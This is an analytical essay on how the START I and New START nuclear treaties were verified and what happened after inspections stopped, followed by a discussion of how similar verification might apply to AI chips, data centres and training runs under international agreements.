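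The next report appeared in July 2010, while the Senate was considering New START. It found that Russia had complied with the central limits throughout the treaty's fifteen years, but that some disputes were unresolved when the treaty expired. The Atlantic Council's *Report finds Russians may not be in compliance* lists the movement of road-mobile missiles and the inspection of reentry vehicles among the resolved issues. The public version did not identify the unresolved ones. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official responsible for compliance, said both sides had agreed to keep them confidential, as The Moscow Times' *U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating* reports.

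Gottemoeller called the remaining disputes minor technical matters. *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010) reports that she also said neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 report, which used the word "violate" about the undeclared launchers. Her claim that there was no history of cheating on the central obligations is easier to defend, because she took cheating to mean an intention to undermine the treaty, and a government can break a reporting rule without that intention.

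Russia published its reply on 7 August 2010, with complaints about the silos, the bombers and the British Trident tests. The Hudson Institute essay *Russia Takes a Swing at Compliance Analysis* calls the Russian document "a rambling mess" and the American report flawed. Both governments had political reasons for their wording. The Obama administration wanted the Senate to approve a new treaty with Russia, and Senator John McCain, who had doubts, called Russia's compliance record a significant concern.

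### Money and intrusion

One of the few public cost figures comes from 1991, when the Defense Department testified that permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and at Magna, Utah, under the INF Treaty cost the United States $12.4 million a year (Smith, *Verification After the New START Treaty*, 2020). Smith, who analysed New START's verification for the Senate intelligence committee, considers this cheap for a count of Russia's new mobile missiles, but notes that Gottemoeller called the Votkinsk operation expensive. The figure excludes travelling inspectors, satellites, and the staff who prepared declarations and hosted visits.

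The parties also argued over small sums. In 1996 they agreed to stop charging for telemetry tapes but did not refund payments already made. In 1998 the United States agreed to reimburse Russia $57,205.20 for weapons exhibitions held before the treaty took effect.

Both governments wanted a verification system that was simpler, less costly and less disruptive to military operations, according to the Congressional Research Service. The two presidents included part of this aim in the preamble of New START. The text published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) calls for verification "adapted, simplified, and made less costly" compared with START I. Still, most people seem to have thought the information had some value. In November 2009 Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican, warned that the United States would lose a significant source of information about Russian forces when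 the treaty expired.

### What the record proves

Thielmann (2010) writes in *New START Verification* of "high confidence in compliance" during START I's fifteen years. No breach of the central limits is known, which could mean that verification deterred cheating, that neither side wanted to cheat, or that cheating went undetected.

The disputes give some support to the first explanation. The United States noticed when a few launchers were in the wrong place and when test data were missing, so it would probably have noticed a large excess of missiles at declared bases. But Russia had made little effort to hide some of these breaches. The 18 SS-25 launchers were inside declared maintenance facilities, and a missing telemetry package is obvious. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of how well the United States could find something Russia was trying to conceal.

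There is also good evidence that Russia had little reason to exceed the limit on delivery vehicles. It could not afford to finish some of its missile shelters, and in December 2001 the four successor states together had 464 fewer delivery vehicles than the treaty allowed. But they were only six warheads below the limit for ballistic missiles. The treaty was probably still shaping that part of their forces, so fear of detection may have mattered more there.

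Hidden cheating is harder to exclude. Smith says of New START that "we've never found anything successfully hidden", and the same applies to START I. According to the 2005 report, the Soviet Union gave SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before it signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, but the United States did not discover this until 1990. The transfers did not violate the treaty, but they show that American intelligence could overlook missiles outside declared sites for more than two years. The report also found no problems with Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty, which Russia later broke with a new cruise missile after inspections under the treaty had ended.

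Fifteen years without the discovery of a hidden Russian missile force is more reassuring if such a force would have been easy to find. As an invented example, suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that one exists. If it would have a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, it would survive fifteen years undetected about 21 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁵), and the analyst's suspicion should fall to about 2 per cent. If the yearly chance is only 2 per cent, the suspicion should fall only to about 8 per cent. Analysts who disagree about the chance of discovery can therefore disagree about how much the same clean record should reassure them.

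On the public evidence, a large secret force seems unlikely, mainly because Russia was struggling to maintain the force it was allowed. A small stock of undeclared missiles remains possible, though it would have added little to Russia's strength. The record alone does not show how much of the good behaviour was due to verification.

Russian archives could help show whether verification deterred cheating. Documents showing that officials considered extra missiles but rejected them for fear of discovery would be evidence that it did. Plans that never mention the idea would suggest that officials were not interested, and factory accounts listing more missiles than Russia declared would point to concealment.

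Another test could use each government's records of its own mistakes. If the US Air Force knew of 40 reporting errors that Russia could have noticed through inspections or satellites, and Russia raised ten of them, Russia's detection rate for unconcealed errors would be 25 per cent. The rate for deliberately concealed errors would presumably be lower.

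## How New START changed the system, and what happened when it stopped

START I expired on 5 December 2009 with no replacement in force, and inspections stopped. The only strategic arms treaty left was the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which allowed each side 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads but did not define a deployed warhead. The United States counted weapons stored near bombers at their bases, while Russia did not count bomber weapons. Each side had to report its number only once, on 31 December 2012.

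Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Inspections resumed that April after a 16-month gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), the two governments kept the basic design of START I but simplified it because they were less worried about blocking every possible way to cheat.

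| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 700 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | No overall limit | 800 |
| Warheads | 6,000 attributed | 1,550, counting actual warheads on missiles and one per bomber |
| Throw-weight | 3,600 metric tons | No limit |
| Spare missiles for mobile launchers | 250 | No limit |
| Unique identifiers | Missiles of mobile types | All ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers |
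| Mobile missile factories | Permanent monitors | 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile leaves |
| Short-notice inspections | 28 a year | 18 a year |
| Telemetry | Nearly every flight test | Up to five launches a year |

### Counting the warheads on each missile

START I calculated warhead totals by multiplying the number of launchers by a listed number of warheads. By 2009 this rule counted many weapons that no longer existed. The United States had converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but had left their missile compartments in place. Each submarine still counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, so the four added 768 warheads to the total. The 50 silos that had held ten-warhead Peacekeepers until 2005 added another 500.

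New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile. A new missile tested with ten reentry vehicles but deployed with three counted as three. The other side therefore did not need flight-test data to work out how many warheads to attribute to the missile, or to determine its throw-weight for the 40 per cent rule. New START also dropped the separate limits on heavy and mobile missiles. The United States wanted more freedom to choose its mix of forces, and was less concerned than in the 1980s about which Soviet weapons were the most destabilising.

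The new rule limited the warheads actually on the missiles, but a country that left New START could add hundreds more without building a new missile. An American plan from 2014 put 1,090 warheads on 240 deployed Trident missiles, or about 4.5 on each. With eight on each, the number START I attributed to a Trident II, the same missiles would carry 1,920.

New START still assigned each bomber an artificial number of warheads. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have counted none. The negotiators settled on one warhead per bomber. A B-52 that had counted as ten under START I now counted as one.

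### How inspectors checked the declared numbers

New START allowed each side ten Type One inspections a year at missile, submarine and bomber bases, and eight Type Two inspections a year at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges.

In a Type One inspection, the team checked the declared weapons at the base and counted the warheads on one missile. START I had required separate inspections for these two jobs. New START allowed ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year. If each Type One inspection counts as two, the total is 28, the same as the START I quota. But a team did both jobs at the same base, so inspectors could visit at most 18 places a year instead of 28.

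The shared database gave the total number of warheads deployed at each base. When inspectors arrived, the host told them how many were on each missile. The team then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles. The host could cover the reentry vehicles, but inspectors still had to be able to see how many there were. The two sides had argued about this for years under START I.

New START allowed a stricter check on an individual missile than START I did. A START I inspector who found six reentry vehicles on an SS-18 had no grounds for complaint, because the treaty counted that type as carrying ten. Under New START, if the host had declared four for that missile, finding six would have shown that the declaration was false.

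Ten inspections a year were still a small sample. As under START I, they were good at deterring a large violation but could easily miss a few extra warheads.

Unique identifiers made it easier to check where the weapons were. New START's database listed the identifier of every item at each facility, and the owner had to update the list when an item moved. Inspectors could read the identifiers on spare missiles at the site and on the deployed missiles and bombers they had selected. START I had tracked individual missiles only if they were of mobile types, but New START also tracked silo-based and submarine missiles. A spare missile in the wrong place was a violation even though New START did not limit the number of spares.

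### Telemetry from a few chosen launches

START I had banned most encryption of telemetry and required a country to hand over tapes after each flight test. Under New START, the new Bilateral Consultative Commission decided how much telemetry the two sides would exchange. The rules are in the treaty's telemetry annex, which the U.S. Department of Defense has published.

Before any launch whose telemetry it might exchange, the testing country had to announce the broadcast frequencies and how the signal would carry the data. It could not encrypt that telemetry or obstruct the other side's reception. On other launches, it could use any method to deny access to the broadcast. A country could therefore share data from tests of a familiar missile and encrypt the telemetry from every test of a new one.

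The two sides handed over their material at the same time, within 60 days of the commission's decision. Each package contained recordings, summaries and a description of the data format, including the length of each word and the order of the bits. The annex does not require an acceleration profile, and its list of interpretive data does not include factors for converting readings into physical units. An analyst might learn that one word in a frame had the value 423 but not that this meant 42.3 metres per second squared. The exchange also left out all telemetry from reentry vehicles.

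The annex required the tester to supply a complete format description for every launch in the exchange, rather than refer to an earlier description. In this respect it was stricter than START I had become.

No limit in New START depended on telemetry, so the exchange served more to show openness than to verify compliance. The Congressional Research Service notes that it still gave each side some insight into the other's missiles.

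### What critics thought the United States had lost

Critics of New START said it would make Russian mobile missiles harder to track. Under START I, American monitors at Votkinsk had counted missiles as they left the factory. New START only required Russia to announce each departure. A satellite operator could use that notice to photograph the shipment, but Russia would give no notice of a missile it meant to hide.

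How much this mattered depends on the number of hidden missiles. If satellites have a 10 per cent chance of noticing any one secret shipment, a single missile would go unnoticed 90 per cent of the time. Ten separate shipments would all go unnoticed about 35 per cent of the time, and 30 would all go unnoticed only about 4 per cent of the time.

Defenders replied that a large hidden force had become unlikely. The Soviet Union had built dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, but Russia was adding fewer than ten a year and might struggle to keep the 700 deployed delivery vehicles that the treaty allowed. At that rate, building 30 hidden missiles would take Russia's entire production for at least three years. The United States also had 15 years of its own records of mobile missiles entering and leaving the force. The old fear that crews would reload their launchers during a nuclear war seemed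 far-fetched, because Russia had never practised reloading.

This was a good argument in 2010, but much of it depended on Russian production staying low. If production rose, the United States would have a less reliable count when it needed a better one.

Russia wanted looser rules partly because the restrictions on mobile missiles had in practice applied only to its forces. Russian officials also argued that mobile missiles made nuclear war less likely because they could survive a first strike, and the American side agreed.

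New START's definition of an ICBM launcher covered any device used to launch an ICBM, whatever it was mounted on, so it included missile trains. Some critics also objected that Russia could build such trains outside the limits, but they relied on the treaty's narrower definition of a mobile launcher, which required a "self-propelled" vehicle, and a railcar needs a locomotive to pull it. The negotiators probably did not write a special definition for missile trains because Russia had closed its last missile-train base in 2007. If the trains had returned, the commission could have decided which inspection rules applied to them.

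The complaint about new missile types is harder to answer. As Senator Kyl had warned, the United States received less information about them under New START's telemetry annex than under START I. The treaty's defenders were right that the new limits did not depend on this information, but American planners still wanted to know what a new Russian missile could do.

Defenders could also point out that there were fewer places to inspect. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up their strategic weapons by the end of 1996, so 18 inspections covered a larger share of the remaining sites than they would have in 1991.

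New START also made it cheaper to take launchers out of service. Under START I, a silo's owner had to excavate it to a depth of eight metres or blow it up to a depth of six. New START kept those options but also let the owner fill the silo with rubble and gravel or devise another method. The other side could ask for a demonstration but could not veto the method. The United States could disable four of the 24 missile tubes on a Trident submarine by removing their hatches and some related parts, while START I would have required it to cut out the whole missile section. This saved a lot of money, but the other side had to accept more conversions that looked reversible.

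### From the pandemic to the suspension

At full quota, the two sides would have carried out 324 inspections in the treaty's first nine years. Gottemoeller and Zhukov give a rate of roughly 2,000 notifications a year for 2017 to 2022. If that rate held from the treaty's start, the total by early 2023 would have been about 24,000.

In 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*), but inspections never resumed. For almost three years, each side therefore received the other's declarations without being able to check them on site.

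Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Vladimir Putin said Russia would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France joined arms control talks. He later said that Russia would keep to the treaty's main limits.

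Russia stopped supplying data updates, treaty notifications and telemetry. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid and responded with countermeasures. It withheld its data update in March 2023 and, from June, withheld telemetry and notifications about the status and location of its missiles and launchers. It also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both sides continued to announce ballistic missile launches under their separate 1988 agreement.

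### After the treaty expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep observing its numerical limits for a time if the United States did the same. The offer covered only those limits, so each side would still have had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

President Donald Trump did not take it up. On the day the treaty expired, he instead called for experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, attributes the refusal to China's nuclear build-up, which made Washington unwilling to limit its own forces in a deal with Russia alone.

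Opinion in Washington was divided. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon arms control official, defended the decision. Two Republican leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) had written in January that Russia "repeatedly and blatantly violated the treaty" while the treaty constrained the United States. Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, gave the Senate the opposite advice. She warned that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. This risk came with counting the warheads actually loaded on missiles, since both countries had missiles with room for more.

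For a few days in February, there were reports of an informal arrangement. PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* says Russia promised to observe the limits as long as the United States did. It also cites an Axios report that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal deal lasting at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that any extension would have to be formal. Later that month, Christopher Yeaw, the American official responsible for arms control, said, "I know of no such agreement," according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026).

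As of December 2026, the two countries exchange no data, telemetry or inspections under a strategic arms treaty. Kommersant reported in October that several Cold War agreements to reduce the risk of accidental war were still in force, including one from 1971. The 1988 agreement on launch notifications never depended on New START and is probably still operating too. There seems to be no public account of which messages the two sides have sent since February.

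Arms control talks have hardly begun. The strategic stability dialogue between Washington and Moscow ended in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* reports that American officials called in February 2026 for multilateral talks that would include China. On 19 November the presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen. In their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The declaration sets no limits or timetable and does not provide for data exchange.

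China has traditionally refused to discuss arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but President Xi Jinping did not repeat that condition in his published remarks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission was one possible sign of movement. But Trump said the same morning that China was asking him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its build-up, which sounds like much the same condition.

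A day later, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, whether with the United States alone or with China as well (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*). He also said that nuclear risks could not be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies, so even the agreed dialogue may start with a dispute over what it should cover.

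### What the United States could confirm without Russian data

The three years between the suspension and the treaty's end are the closest available test of how well national monitoring works alone. The limits still applied and Russia said it was respecting them, but it made no data declarations, and American inspectors had not visited since 2020.

After the suspension, American officials were still confident in reporting that "Russia did not engage in any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. One would expect this, because satellites can count silos and submarines, and a large build-up involves a lot of visible work.

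Warhead numbers were much less certain. The State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times. When the total is so close to the limit, even a good estimate cannot show whether Russia exceeded it. If analysts put the total at 1,540 with a margin of error of 2 per cent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1,509 to 1,571.

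With declared data, U.S. inspectors could have compared individual missiles with the numbers Russia gave for them, although they could not have counted every warhead. Without that data, the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) could not give Russia's totals or show how far Russia had reduced its forces.

The test makes national monitoring look more capable than it is, because American analysts already had declared data and inspection reports going back to the 1990s, and identifiers for every missile Russia had listed until 2023. A government watching a country that had never declared anything would know far less. And as under START I, the lack of evidence for a large hidden force may mean only that Russia did not want one.

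Old declarations also become less useful as a force changes. Suppose Russia replaces ten missiles a year, and analysts cannot tell whether each new missile carries one warhead or four. After three years, the lowest and highest possible totals for the 30 new missiles differ by 90 warheads, or about 6 per cent of the treaty's limit. The total number of missiles could stay the same throughout, so a satellite count would show no change.

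## Declaring AI chips, data centres and training runs

No government has a record of a rival's AI computing like the one American analysts built up of Russian missiles. Several researchers have proposed agreements that would create such a record, often using START I or New START as a precedent.

Most of the proposals start with hardware, because it is the easiest part of AI development to count. Companies train the largest AI models by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months in data centres, buildings full of networked computers. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which its owner can copy like any other file. The proposals therefore usually measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

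### A counterpart for each part of START I

| START I | Proposed AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data base | A register of data centres, with the number and type of chips in each | Companies own most of the chips and move them often |
| Notifications | Notices of chip transfers, new data centres and large training runs | Chips can change from a permitted use to a banned one without moving |
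| Unique identifiers | A serial number or secret key in every chip | Owners already have many chips without suitable security features |
| Telemetry tapes | Records of each training run | The other side has no recording of its own |
| Factory monitors | Inspectors at chip factories | Many of the factories are in other countries |
| Displays on request | Short-notice requests to return particular chips | Returning a chip interrupts its work |
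| On-site inspections | Inspections of data centres | Inspectors come close to valuable secrets |
| National technical means | Satellites, power use, customs records and financial data | These show buildings, energy and purchases but not calculations |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres and training runs. A government could use five of them without the suspected country's help. Three are inspections, which need that country's permission, and two depend on features that manufacturers would have to build into chips. For data centre inspections, the survey cites New START's 18 visits a year and START I's permanent factory monitors as precedents.

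A notice of a chip transfer could look much like START I's notice for a spare missile and list the dates, the two locations and the identifiers. A notice of a training run would need to list the site, the number of chips, the dates and the expected training compute.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which go beyond declaration and would require an authority to approve training runs before they begin. START I did not require such approval for missile tests. Four of the eight rely on mathematical proofs that a training run happened as declared, and five rely on tamper-proof cameras. Only one would move chips into a limited set of monitored facilities, which would be roughly equivalent to START I's restricted areas for mobile launchers.

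*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks, which correspond to checking that declarations are correct and that they are complete. For correctness, inspectors would have to confirm that declared models and test results are what their owner claims. For completeness, they would have to establish that known data centres are doing no undeclared work and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

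### What the declared chips could train

A register of chips is useful because it limits what a country could have trained. Suppose that a country declares a data centre with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, when it works with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

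20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

At 100 per cent, the figure would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶. No training run at this site could exceed that in 90 days, whatever its owner wrote in the log. The same arithmetic gives the number of chips needed for a run of a given size, again at 40 per cent:

| Training compute | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
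| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 7,900 |

The limit depends on time as well as hardware. If 800 chips were missing from a register, their owner could use them to pass 10²⁵ operations in a year. An agreement would also have to specify the number format, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

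The register also allows a ledger like the one for missiles. Suppose the owner of the 20,000 chips declares a single run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations over the 90 days. If the chips did nothing else, they averaged 32 per cent of their top speed. An outsider who knows only that such chips usually achieve between 30 and 50 per cent would expect a total between 4.7 × 10²⁵ and 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The declared run fits that range, but the chips could also have carried out a second, undeclared run of up to 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists better estimates of this percentage among the unsolved research problems.

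START I avoided disputes over which silos were empty by counting every operational silo as full. An AI agreement could count every chip as training at top speed all day, which would avoid disputes over what percentage of its capacity is used for training. But most owners also use their chips to run finished models for customers, so a limit calculated this way would restrict ordinary business as well as training. Counting an empty silo as full did not affect its owner outside the treaty.

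### Chips with identifiers

A chip can have an identifier that is harder to copy than START I's production numbers. Its maker can store a secret key in the chip, which the chip uses to compute a response to each new challenge from an inspector's computer. A cheater who copied the chip's serial number would still have to extract the key to impersonate the chip.

The same exchange can help locate the chip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if a trusted server receives the answer four milliseconds after asking, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive. Export officials do not use it yet, but they could introduce it with existing technology.

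Another idea in the same paper is to ask an owner at short notice to send particular chips back. This resembles START I's displays on request. An owner who had secretly resold a chip would struggle to produce it, though a small random sample could easily miss a few resold chips.

Monitoring chip factories, as American monitors did the missile plant in Votkinsk, would give the register a starting point. Wasil and colleagues note that only a few companies can make advanced chips, and the most advanced factories depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or number of machines.

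The United States and the Soviet Union made their own missiles, while the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading American AI chips. A chip register shared by the United States and China would need information from factories that neither government controls. It would also have to cover chips already in use. START I had the same difficulty with SS-25 missiles that left Votkinsk before the monitors arrived, but there were far fewer of those missiles than there are AI chips in use.

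Small percentage errors matter more with chips than with missiles. If a country has a million AI chips and its register is wrong by 0.5 per cent, 5,000 chips are unaccounted for. At the rates in the example, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The same percentage error in the Soviet Union's declared total for 1990 would have been 12 or 13 delivery vehicles.

### Data centres outside the register

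A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off most of it as heat. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and detect the heat, and grid data may show where the power goes. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a promise not to interfere with satellites, as in START I, would make this monitoring more useful.

Large AI data centres are easier to identify than small ones. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the 32,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days draw about 45 megawatts. A site that size needs substantial electrical equipment. The 3,200 chips needed for a run of 10²⁵ operations in the same time draw only about 4.5 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do, so an analyst could see the building and have no reason to suspect it.

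Power readings can also help check a declared site, but only roughly. The 20,000-chip data centre would draw 28 megawatts, so a 5 per cent error in the reading would be 1.4 megawatts, or the consumption of 1,000 chips. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse energy measurements to detect only large violations.

Customs and financial records offer another check. If a country imports many more chips than its declared data centres can hold, the rest must be somewhere else. This check works less well for a country that makes its own chips. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply. As that supply grows, American sales records will cover a smaller share of Chinese computing.

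*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out work in secret data centres. Hidden missiles posed the same problem, but their owner could not test them without being seen, whereas an AI model can be tested inside a secret data centre and then moved elsewhere as a file.

People may be the best source of evidence about such a site. A large training run needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, and one of them might report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. It says all three could be put into practice soon, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

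### Checking a training run without a broadcast

Under START I, each government could check the other's telemetry tapes against its own recordings of the missile's broadcast. A training run emits heat and draws power, but neither shows what the chips are calculating, so a government that received a rival's training log would have no recording of its own to check it against.

It could instead have part of the calculation repeated. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at that moment. If the developer also keeps the code and the training data in order, another computer can start from one checkpoint, repeat the same steps and see whether it arrives at the next. A check might work like this:

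1. During the run, the developer sends the other side a hash of each checkpoint. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. It does not reveal the contents, but almost any change to the file produces a different hash.
2. After the run, the other side chooses a few intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats those intervals with the developer's code and data.
4. The two sides compare the results with the saved checkpoints, and the checkpoints with the hashes sent earlier.

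The hashes stop the developer from inventing new checkpoints once it knows which intervals the other side has chosen.

In the 90-day example, a checkpoint every six hours would divide the run into 360 intervals. Repeating ten of them would take about 3 per cent of the original computing. A trusted computer with 1,000 chips of the same type would need 50 days to do this, assuming that it could hold the model and worked as efficiently. If the developer had falsified a fifth of the intervals, ten random checks would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it had falsified only four intervals, the chance would be about 11 per cent.

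Repeating a run honestly may also give slightly different results, because chips round numbers as they calculate and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The two sides would have to agree on how large a difference to accept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists testing for code and data made to deceive such partial checks as an unsolved problem.

Even a perfect match would show only that the declared run took place, not that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, the inspectors would have to add up the computing in all declared work and compare the total with the capacity of the registered chips, which brings back the uncertainty about how heavily the chips were used.

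*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes giving the other side something closer to its own recording. A device on the data centre's outside connection would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out. If questions arose later, the owner would have to show that its declared work produced exactly that traffic. The other side would hold the hashes from the start, so the owner could not change the traffic record to fit its explanation.

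Recording devices at data centres would resemble START I telemetry sharing in many ways, but they would depend on access. American receivers on Shemya Island picked up Soviet missile signals without Soviet permission. A device at a Chinese or American data centre would need the host's consent, and an undeclared data centre would have no device. The host would also have to be sure that the device recorded only what the two sides had agreed.

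Repeating part of a training run also reveals more than sharing a telemetry tape, much of which the tester could leave unexplained. The computer repeating it needs the weights, the code and the training data for that part. Proposals therefore rely on a small computer centre that both sides have physically secured and that can report whether the results match without releasing the files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats building such centres as work still to do.

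### How ready the methods are

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about verification in one case, where models are trained on very large numbers of specialised chips with verification features built in. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the likely obstacles would be no worse than those that negotiators overcame in nuclear arms control. He roughly estimates that inspections would cost no more than those that countries already accept under nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

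Baker assumes that engineers will find a secure and affordable way to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets. He also recognises that governments currently give AI security a lower priority than nuclear weapons, so they may accept less inconvenience for it. The nuclear record supports his advice to begin with a limited system and strengthen it later. American and Soviet inspectors gained experience with intermediate-range missiles before START I opened long-range missile bases to them.

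Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier non-proliferation system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. A register of AI chips would have the same gap if inspectors visited only registered data centres.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a later and more technical working paper also led by Baker, draws on 18 expert interviews. It covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months and proposes six largely independent sources of evidence, so that the system could still work if one failed. One uses features in the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

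| Method | State of development | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, customs and financial data | Governments already use them for other purposes | Better ways to recognise small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Could begin with little preparation | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
| Visits to data centres | Possible now | Many inspectors, and reliable chip logs to reveal past training |
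| Location checks by signal delay | Possible with existing technology | Secure keys and trusted servers |
| Network recorders and power sensors | In development | Equipment that both sides trust, and methods for analysing the data |
| Security features inside chips | Common in simple forms | Protection against a state with physical control of the chip |

Inspection visits are probably the easiest method to overrate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspections could be deployed now, but are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level includes destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's developers consider that level not yet feasible. Inspectors could count chips now if a government let them in, but they could not yet be sure what the chips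 had been used for.

Wasil and colleagues point to a discouraging precedent for protection inside the chip. In 2021, Nvidia sold graphics chips that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed it down. By 2022, developers of mining software had defeated this limit with far fewer resources than a state has. A treaty feature would presumably be much better protected, but it would also face much stronger opponents.

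*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that both the chip features and the attached devices will be possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. Its overall conclusion, that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, is plausible but conditional.

### Secrets, numbers and the pace of change

Part of the secrecy problem looks manageable. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, so disclosing the addresses of data centres should not be impossible. Many of those addresses are already public.

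The contents of a data centre are harder to inspect safely, because anyone who copied a model's weights would have the model, whereas an inspector who looked at a covered warhead could not take it away. The risk also falls on private companies, which may have customers' data on the same machines and competitors in the inspecting country. The AI equivalent of START I's covers for reentry vehicles is software that can prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, but this software is much less mature than the covers were.

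There are also more items to declare. The data centre in the example alone has more than four times as many chips as the two sides together had strategic delivery vehicles in 1990. Computers can read and compare the identifiers quickly, so the size of the list is not itself a serious obstacle. Explaining every chip that breaks, goes back for repair or moves to another server is harder. Nobody could follow START I's elimination procedures for each failed chip.

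Operators can also change what a chip is used for much faster than a crew can change a missile's load. Adding warheads takes a crew and equipment at the missile's base, while a data centre operator can use software to switch a group of chips from serving customers to training a model. Satellite photographs of the building before and after the switch would look the same.

The meaning of a limit on training compute would also change over time, because AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. An SS-18, by contrast, counted as ten warheads throughout the life of START I. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for two years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about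 1.25 × 10²⁴, and its developer would need 400 chips for 90 days instead of 3,200.

A commission like START I's could lower the limit regularly, but each reduction would bring more companies and smaller data centres under inspection. Each reduction would also need the agreement of a government that might be benefiting from the old limit.

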